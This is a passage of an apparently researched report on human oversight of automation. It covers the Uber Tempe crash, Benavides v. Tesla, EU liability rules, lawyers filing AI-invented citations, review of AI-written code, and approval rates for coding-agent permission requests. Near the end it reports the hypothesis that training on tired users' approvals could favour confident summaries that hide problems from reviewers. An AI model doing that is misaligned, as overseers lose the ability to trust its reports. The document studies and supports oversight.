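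Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misread an object. Doing the job correctly therefore usually meant not intervening.

Until the autumn of 2017, two people shared this work in each Uber test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat beside them with a laptop and noted anything odd. Uber then installed the tablet, which made taking notes easier, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could put more test cars on the road. The NTSB found that the remaining operator had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it. The change also removed a colleague who could help watch the road and whose presence reminded the driver of her duties.

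Vasquez had three weeks of training, which covered the system's limits and pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. She had completed this loop 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

### The last six seconds

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her in time, but its software never correctly identified her or predicted her path.

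| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
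| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause without emergency braking or an alert | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she had been moving steadily towards the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

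Uber had added the one-second pause because the software raised false alarms that could make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no signal that it had begun. When it ended, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, not just to make the impact less severe.

The alert probably came too late for anyone to react. Nineteen minutes earlier, the car had warned Vasquez that the system was disengaging, and she had taken the wheel three seconds later. She responded adequately to that warning, but the experience may also have led her to expect a warning whenever she needed to take over.

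The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors, but an independent closed-track test found that the same model could avoid a dummy pushing a bicycle or at least slow down a great deal before hitting it.

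### What the investigators found

Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Records from a streaming service showed that her account was playing a television show throughout.

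The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It named as the probable cause the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone.

It also found that Uber had contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber filmed every operator but rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, of whom it retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's recordings, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

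Eighteen violations found in such occasional checks suggest that there were more. Uber should also have recognised from them that operators' attention was failing across the programme. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber adopted measures that did not depend on finding better drivers. It put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera system that sent an immediate alert to the car and a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

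### A conviction and a settlement

*Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* (Vanian, 2018) reported that Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within eleven days. Neither side disclosed the amount. Because of the settlement, no civil court compared Uber's fault with that of its employee.

The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the criminal case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no reasons in her letter. She returned the case for a decision on Vasquez. She recommended that an expert first establish what a person in the driver's seat would have seen, because the video of the crash probably did not show this accurately.

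Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee. She had told the NTSB that she was using the tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Because she pleaded guilty, no trial tested the lawyers' version. If it was right, Uber's own messages had distracted her, and the company would bear more of the blame, though she would still bear some.

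### Why it is hard to watch a system that rarely fails

Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at watching for rare events. In an experiment that Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and had to report an occasional double step. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour.

Lyell and Coiera's review found that consistently accurate automation adds to the problem. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people perform two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in both conditions. The experiment, which the NTSB cites, suggests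 that Uber took a risk by having one person both keep watch and take notes.

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road does not fully solve the problem. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, mentions a Volvo experiment, published by Trent Victor and colleagues in 2018, in which almost 30% of drivers let a semi-autonomous car hit an object. Drivers on a test track supervised a car that steered and braked well for 30 minutes. The researchers had told them about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car ahead then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a bag for which their own car would not brake. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed while looking straight at the object. They saw the danger but expected the car to deal with it.

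Some participants may have trusted the researchers to keep them safe on a test track, so the figure may be lower on a public road. The result still weakens the NTSB's conclusion about what an attentive operator would have done in Tempe. An operator who had watched the road throughout would have had time to brake, but might have spent some of that time waiting for the car to act, especially since Uber told operators not to step in too early.

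The participants in these experiments were trying to do the task and failed anyway, so the experiments don't show that automation makes people stream television. The NTSB calls Vasquez's distraction deliberate, but also "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both can be true if reliable automation makes it more tempting to do something else. The other 18 operators are some evidence that it does, although many people use their phones in ordinary cars too.

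### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to supervise it. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

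Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding, was not looking at the road, and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in the way. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for.

Tesla had successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes an earlier trial over a fatal crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. In Benavides, the victims were for the first time people outside the car, who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot and could not have supervised it.

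In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, and under Florida law Tesla owes only its own share of that:

$129 million × 0.33 ≈ $42.6 million.

According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), $19.5 million of this goes to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla, and McGee's share of the fault does not reduce them. Tesla, with a third of the fault, therefore owes about $243 million, almost three-quarters of the $329 million the jury awarded in all. The victims had sued McGee separately and settled with him.

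Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Several outside groups have filed arguments:

- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups oppose a legal duty on carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry.
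- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as reported in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.
- An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such verdicts encourage firms to make safer products, according to Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*.

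The proposed limit would lower the award only if the court based it on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory damages. Tripling that share gives a limit of about $128 million, which would bring the total down to roughly $170 million. Tripling the full $129 million gives a limit of $387 million, well above the current award.

The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again argued that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The percentages and the damages may therefore still change.

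### Testing the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology. According to her 2019 paper, as quoted in The Straits Times, this can happen "accidentally or intentionally". Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Many accounts of these events focused on operators' mistakes, although confusing equipment had played a part.

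One way to apply the idea to a case is to compare what the person controlled with the consequences they bore. Vasquez controlled her phone, the wheel and the brake, but she did not decide to remove her colleague, switch off Volvo's emergency braking or make the software pause before braking. She was nevertheless the only one charged with a crime. Uber also bore some consequences, since it paid Herzberg's family, left Arizona and stopped testing on public roads for nine months. Elish's term therefore describes the criminal outcome well but fits the crash as a whole less well.

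Many people would reply that a distracted operator was at fault regardless. Police called the crash "entirely avoidable" (Insurance Journal, 2019), and the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". This is a good argument against calling her blameless. She had four tasks, not one, but none of them required her to look at a phone. She knew the rule against phones, and most people would expect a driver to stay off the phone even without such a rule.

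But Vasquez's fault does not cancel Uber's. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, or if Volvo's braking system had been on, even with Vasquez looking at her phone. Neither Vasquez nor Uber can therefore use the other's failure as a defence. Uber's decisions also affected every car in the fleet. Vasquez's lawyer told the court that with only one employee in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

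*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to take over instantly in such a situation. Probably no one could if the warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. But Vasquez's job was to watch the road before any warning came, and the case against her is based on her conduct in those earlier seconds.

McGee fits Elish's description less well than Vasquez does, because he was pressing the accelerator and so controlled more of what the car did. The jury gave him most of the fault. But if Autopilot's design did contribute to the crash, as the jury found, accepting Tesla's argument that he was solely responsible would have made him a moral crumple zone. Prosecutors decide whether to charge each person or company with a crime, while the Florida jury had to divide 100% of the fault. No jury divided fault for the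 Tempe crash, so the two cases do not show that juries are fairer than prosecutors.

### Who pays under civil law

A person who is injured by a partly automated system may have several claims, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | What the injured person has to show | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's negligence | The operator did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The operator or their insurer |
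| Vicarious liability | An employee was negligent in the course of their work | The employer |
| Employer's own negligence | The employer was careless in staffing, training or supervision | The employer |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | The maker |

Vasquez was criminally charged because of her inattention. In a civil case, the same inattention would have made Uber, as her employer, liable to Herzberg's family, even if Uber had supervised her perfectly. Uber would therefore have gained little by blaming her. McGee was a customer, so Tesla was not liable for his conduct, and blaming him could reduce what it owed.

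#### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The new directive, which applies from December 2026, divides fault differently from Florida law. If a defect and another person's carelessness together cause an injury, the maker owes the victim full compensation and can then try to recover part of it from the other person. Under this rule, the maker in Benavides would owe the whole $129 million, though European courts usually award far less and the directive does not provide for punitive damages. A court can reduce what the maker owes if the victim was careless. In the Tempe case, that would have raised the question of why Herzberg was crossing where she was.

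The victim still has to show a defect, but a court can presume one if the technology makes proof too difficult or if the maker refuses a court order to disclose evidence. It also presumes one if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. The AI Act's requirement that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively could become such a rule. A firm that substantially modifies a product and puts it into service counts as its maker, which would be relevant to a company that rebuilds another firm's car, as Uber did.

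The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so someone who misses out on a job because of a biased ranking, or is turned down by a bank because of a wrong score, has no claim under it.

#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a firm's breach of duty had caused the system's harmful output, which is often the hardest part to prove. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

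The withdrawal matters less for human review than one might expect, because the directive might not have covered a case in which a loan officer or recruiter had signed off on the decision. According to the proposal's preamble, the directive did not need to cover harm from a human decision in which the AI system only gave advice, because such harm can be traced to the human in the usual way. The experiments on hiring and medicine cast doubt on this reasoning, since advice can change a decision without the person noticing. National fault laws continue to apply to these decisions.

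### Capacity to control as a test of fault

How those national laws should treat a reviewer is the subject of a 2026 article by the legal scholar Marnie Silva Urdaneta. As presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), she argues that fault should depend on whether the person had a material capacity to control the process, and whether they used it. A signature on the decision is not enough. She sets four conditions for effective control:

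1. access to the relevant information;
2. a working understanding of the system;
3. a real possibility of contradicting it;
4. effective power to intervene.

She treats records of what happened as a means of proving these conditions and not as a fifth one.

Jana, the invented loan officer, does not meet the last two conditions for loans above 10,000 euros, because she has to follow the colour on the screen. If someone sued over a refusal of this kind, she would have a good defence even though she had signed the refusal letter.

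Vasquez would probably meet most of the conditions. She could see the road, had learned about the system's limits and could brake at any time, although the car gave no warning that its software was having trouble. By this test, she had control and failed to use it. But the conditions as listed do not cover whether a person can stay attentive for a whole shift, which was the weakness in Uber's plan. Crootof and colleagues list time among the things a responsible person needs, and sustained attention could be added for anyone who monitors a system. Otherwise an employer could meet all four conditions and still give someone a job that most people cannot do for long.

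Silva Urdaneta adds that if the reviewer lacked control, liability does not automatically pass to the deployer or provider, because a court still has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered. She also says that poor oversight creates liability only if it caused harm, and refers to loss of chance, a doctrine that lets a court compensate someone for a lost opportunity. Suppose proper review would have had a 40% chance of catching an error that cost someone 50,000 euros. A court that applies the doctrine could award 20,000 euros. A court that required proof that review would probably have caught the error would award nothing.

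She compares Spain and France, where the rules on employer liability may lead to different results. In France, an employee who acts within the limits of the job usually does not have to compensate third parties personally. In Spain, an employer can in principle avoid liability by proving that it took proper care, so its records of training and supervision matter more.

### From the road to the office

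Uber's management failures could occur in any office. The company merged two jobs when a new tool made one of them easier, relied on a rule it seldom checked, and collected recordings that almost nobody watched. An insurer or bank that logs every click but never looks at how long its reviewers spend on a file has much the same problem. The Volvo experiment also suggests that opening a file is a poor measure of attention, because someone can look straight at a problem and still assume the system has dealt with it.

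The research on rare failures applies less directly to people who review files. Uber's cars had completed about 50,000 trips around the loop before the fatal one, whereas a reviewer who checks 110 files a day from a system that is right 99% of the time will encounter about one mistake a day. That should make it easier for the reviewer to stay alert. But drivers find out about a serious mistake at once, while a reviewer, like the recruiters, may never hear about a wrongful refusal.

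The biggest difference between driving and office decisions is the time available. A driver has to act while the car is moving, but reviewers can take their time over most loans, job applications and insurance claims. They can read the file before deciding, ask a colleague for a second opinion, or reopen the case the next week. An employer that gives its reviewers only seconds has usually chosen to do so, and will find it harder than a carmaker to argue that there was too little time.

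A crash is also easier to reconstruct than an office decision. Investigators in Tempe knew where Vasquez was looking and what the software was doing, often to a tenth of a second. A bank's file may show only that an employee clicked "refuse". If the applicant sues, neither side can easily prove whether the employee was careless, had too little time, or relied on a misleading score.

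## Staff who approve what a language model produced: court filings and code

Loan officers and recruiters review a score or a ranking. A language model, a program that generates text in response to instructions, produces much longer output for review, such as a legal argument with thirty citations or several hundred lines of code. One citation or line may be wrong while the rest is sound, and the wrong part reads just as smoothly. Invented material of this kind is usually called a hallucination.

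Lawyers and software engineers both approve a language model's output under their own names. A lawyer has a personal legal duty to check a court filing, and the most basic check takes minutes. An engineer who approves code is usually accountable only to an employer, and checking the code properly can take longer than generating it.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their claims. In 1989 the Supreme Court described this as a personal duty that the signer can't delegate. English barristers and solicitors must not mislead the court, even to help a client. Both duties apply whether a person or a language model wrote the draft.

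A lawyer checking a citation has to find out whether the case exists, whether it contains the quoted words and whether it supports the argument. Looking up a case takes about a minute, so half an hour would be enough to find every invented case among thirty citations. Checking that a case supports the argument takes longer because someone has to read the judgment. Even so, few reviewers in the earlier examples had as much power, information and time as a lawyer has before filing.

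### Invented cases in New York and London

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline over an injury on a flight. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a reply to the airline's request to dismiss the case. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up the cases it cited.

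At least six of the decisions did not exist, according to Damien Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, Schwartz and LoDuca stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to every judge named on an invented opinion. Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and penalised them partly for standing by the cases instead of correcting the record.

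Schwartz trusted the software and told the court he had not realised it could invent cases. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and did not know he had used ChatGPT. Automation bias can therefore explain Schwartz's mistake but not LoDuca's. A second signature adds little if the person signing assumes the first person has checked the work.

The English High Court ruled on two such cases together in *Ayinde* in June 2025. In one, a trainee barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against a London council. She denied using AI, but the court concluded that she had either used it or deliberately invented the cases. It held that her conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but did not start them, partly because she was inexperienced and questions remained about her supervision. It referred her to her regulator.

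The other case was a claim for £89 million against two banks. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The client had done the legal research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court also referred this solicitor to his regulator. It warned that penalties for false citations can range from a public rebuke to a referral to the police.

### Supervisors and firms

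The judges in *Ayinde* also called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures that ensure lawyers check their work. They said that courts in future cases would ask whether those leaders had done so.

Most American states base their professional rules for lawyers on a model from the American Bar Association. Partners must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures to keep its lawyers within the rules, and supervisors have a similar duty towards the lawyers they oversee. In July 2024 the association applied these duties to generative AI, advising managers to set clear policies and train their staff. Under Rule 11, a firm normally shares responsibility when one of its lawyers breaches the duty that comes with signing a court filing.

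American courts have divided the blame in different ways:

- In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (February 2025), a lawyer used his firm's AI tool to write a filing in which eight of the nine cited cases were invented. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two colleagues who had signed without reading the filing paid $1,000 each.
- In *Lacey v. State Farm* (May 2025), a lawyer sent an AI-assisted outline to colleagues at another firm, who did not know how he had prepared it. Nobody checked the citations. A court-appointed official ordered the two firms to pay about $31,100 and penalised no individual.
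- In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to two filings, and two colleagues did not check them. Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She spared their firm because it had warned its lawyers about AI and had a policy on its use.

The firm in *Johnson* had done roughly what the bar association advises, and the false citations still reached the court. A policy can protect a firm from a penalty without getting anyone to check citations in a legal database. Requiring whoever signs to have a copy of every cited case would be more effective, because a missing copy would reveal an invented case before filing.

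### What the count of cases can show

Charlotin's database listed 149 cases on 9 June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. Vaquill, a legal technology vendor, reported 2,184 on 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American. The database grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and has grown at a fairly steady rate of about five a day since then. Some of this growth may come from better reporting, because Charlotin also adds older cases as people send them in.

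Charlotin's total includes lawyers and people who represent themselves; the latter account for three of five early entries from April to June 2023. He generally counts a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, though he includes some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total omits invented citations that nobody notices and those that a lawyer withdraws before the court comments on them.

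A count of court filings that contain invented cases leaves out filings in which a lawyer found and removed them all. The count can also rise while checking improves. Suppose lawyers submit 10,000 AI-assisted filings in one year and leave invented cases in 2% of them. The next year they submit 100,000 and leave invented cases in 0.5%. The count rises from 200 to 500.

The database is good evidence that clear liability does not make every lawyer check. It can't show how many lawyers would check without the threat of a penalty, so it doesn't show that liability has failed. A court could find out more by checking the citations in a random sample of filings every year.

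Software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post on *AI Hallucination Cases*, wrote that he had naively hoped the publicity around *Mata* would put lawyers on their guard. Many people had expected it to solve the problem. Manasco reasoned similarly in *Johnson* that if fines and embarrassment worked, she would have fewer earlier cases to cite. But her reasoning has the same weakness as the count, because judges do not see the filings that lawyers corrected in time.

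A penalty can motivate lawyers to check a filing only if they suspect that something might be wrong. Schwartz did not know that he needed to check, and LoDuca thought Schwartz had checked. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation after three years of news coverage. But a lawyer who has checked 50 correct citations in a row may still skip the next one, much as Uber's test driver stopped watching a car that seldom failed.

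### Twice as many code changes

Engineers propose a change to a program in a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject before someone merges it into the shared code. A reviewer's approval is often required before the merge, like a lawyer's signature on a court filing. But a lawyer can check a citation by looking up the case, while a reviewer has to work out what the code will do in situations its author may not have considered.

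*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They calculated output from the 564 who had been active for at least three months.

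| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

Output was 2.09 times the earlier level, but AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and output across the company was rising anyway. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its previous level. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

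The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of reviewers grew by only half. People reviewed more code than before, but they could not keep up with the increase. For every 1,000 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 3,100 in the later one. The number that no person had reviewed rose from about 110 to about 990, while the number with a written comment from a human reviewer rose from about 390 to 650.

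#### What the study can say about review quality

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell by six percentage points. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality because it can stay high when reviewers become more lenient. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

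These results do not show that reviewers were catching mistakes. A team may fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, or may not discover it for a year. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

A silent approval may mean that the reviewer barely looked, or that a small change was obviously correct. When the researchers compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the others. They received about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Reviewers who engaged with AI-written code therefore do not seem to have approved it without scrutiny. The main change was that the company sent more work of every kind to automated review and later approved some of it automatically.

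#### Review in open-source projects

Public projects show a similar decline in review, but it isn't clear that AI caused it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. About 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use were reviewed by someone other than their author, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. A few people who use AI heavily and seldom ask for reviews could produce this pattern, even if most contributors treat both kinds of code alike.

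*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing, and projects approved these faster and with less scrutiny than changes by core members. This is surprising because an outsider is less likely to know what a change might break. The changes may have been smaller or safer, but a project that relies on code owners to understand the code has reason to check.

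### Amazon's reported sign-off rule

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had several serious outages, including one that lasted six hours. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal note that mentioned a "trend of incidents" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes.

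Amazon disputes this. It told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement, that only one of the incidents it reviewed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary on the outages, reports the company's explanation that an engineer had acted on inaccurate information. If so, requiring sign-off only for AI-written code might not have prevented the incident, because a person made the change. Such a rule can miss decisions that AI influenced in other ways.

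Senior sign-off also takes a lot of time. Suppose one senior engineer has two hours a day to review everything that a team of eight produces. At the earlier rate in He and colleagues' study, the team would submit about eight pull requests per working day, leaving 15 minutes for each. At the later rate, it would submit about 17, leaving seven minutes for each. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the review time per line of a typical change would fall from about 25 seconds to seven.

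The engineer could double her review time, but she would have less time for her own work. She could also skim the easy changes and read the risky ones carefully, which would be sensible if she could tell them apart in advance. If a fault then causes an outage, the record will include her approval of the change, but not the fact that she had only seven minutes to review it. Customers would normally make any claim against the company, while she might face discipline from her employer.

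### How developers answer an agent's requests

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to edit files, run tests and enter commands by itself. Many agents can ask permission before each step. The user then becomes a reviewer who may have to approve dozens or hundreds of requests a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. The company's earlier figure was 93%, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, which suggests they pay more attention to plans. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, not because they think it is dangerous.

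Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the system would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, though testers who got through many requests may also have been quicker to click from the start.

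The company's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, and missed the other 116. The testers had refused only six of those 116, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to those of the automated check, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands the software missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

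Anthropic published these figures to justify changing its product. The test probably makes people look worse than they would at work, because the testers were not using their own code and had little to lose, but about six in seven still approved a command that was meant to look dangerous. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for how often auto mode blocked harmless commands during the test, so the results do not show how much it would hinder users.

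A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or told the agent not to ask again about a command. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Experiments on cognitive surrender

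People may approve a model's answers without thinking because they are tired, but they also do so when they have only a few questions to deal with. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School tested this in three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own reasoning.

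Participants answered seven puzzles, each of which had a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say 10. Some participants could ask a chatbot as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation each time.

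The table shows the share of correct answers, whether or not participants consulted the chatbot.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (359 people) | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3 (450 people), no reward | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because people without it also got more than half of their answers wrong, often for the same reason. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People with the chatbot were also more confident, by about 12 points out of 100, although roughly half of its answers were wrong.

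If the chatbot was right half the time, average accuracy with it was about 51%, above the 45.8% that people achieved alone. On these figures, using it would have raised average accuracy even if it had been right on only about 37% of the puzzles. Accepting answers from a fairly reliable system can be reasonable for someone who just wants more right answers, but it is a serious failing in a reviewer whose job is to catch wrong ones.

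In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy by about 14 points without the chatbot and 13 with it, but did not clearly change how well people told its good advice from its bad advice. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. The rewards and feedback made people more careful in general, but they still did about 19 points worse when the chatbot was wrong than they did without it.

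This is relevant to lawyers and engineers, who usually have a reason to be right but seldom learn immediately that they were wrong. The experiment combined the reward with feedback, so it can't show whether a reward or a penalty would work without feedback. Participants were also solving puzzles outside their profession and weren't responsible for checking the chatbot. Shaw and Nave measured something close to automation bias. Their claim that people stop reasoning goes further than what they measured, since someone may think about a puzzle, reach the same wrong answer and then accept it from the chatbot.

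### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents, and argue that people who oversee agents gradually lose the abilities they need to do so. A user who has lost touch with the work relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make the agents worse. Developers may treat approvals as a sign that an agent did well and use them in training. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could favour those over summaries that reveal a problem, giving the next reviewer even less reason to look closely. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a possibility, not as something researchers have observed over several rounds of training.

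The evidence for lost skill is also incomplete. Part of it comes from other fields, including colonoscopy, where the results are mixed. He and colleagues measured how much engineers reviewed, not whether they became worse at it. In Anthropic's test, the decline happened within a single session, so the cause may be tiredness that goes away overnight.

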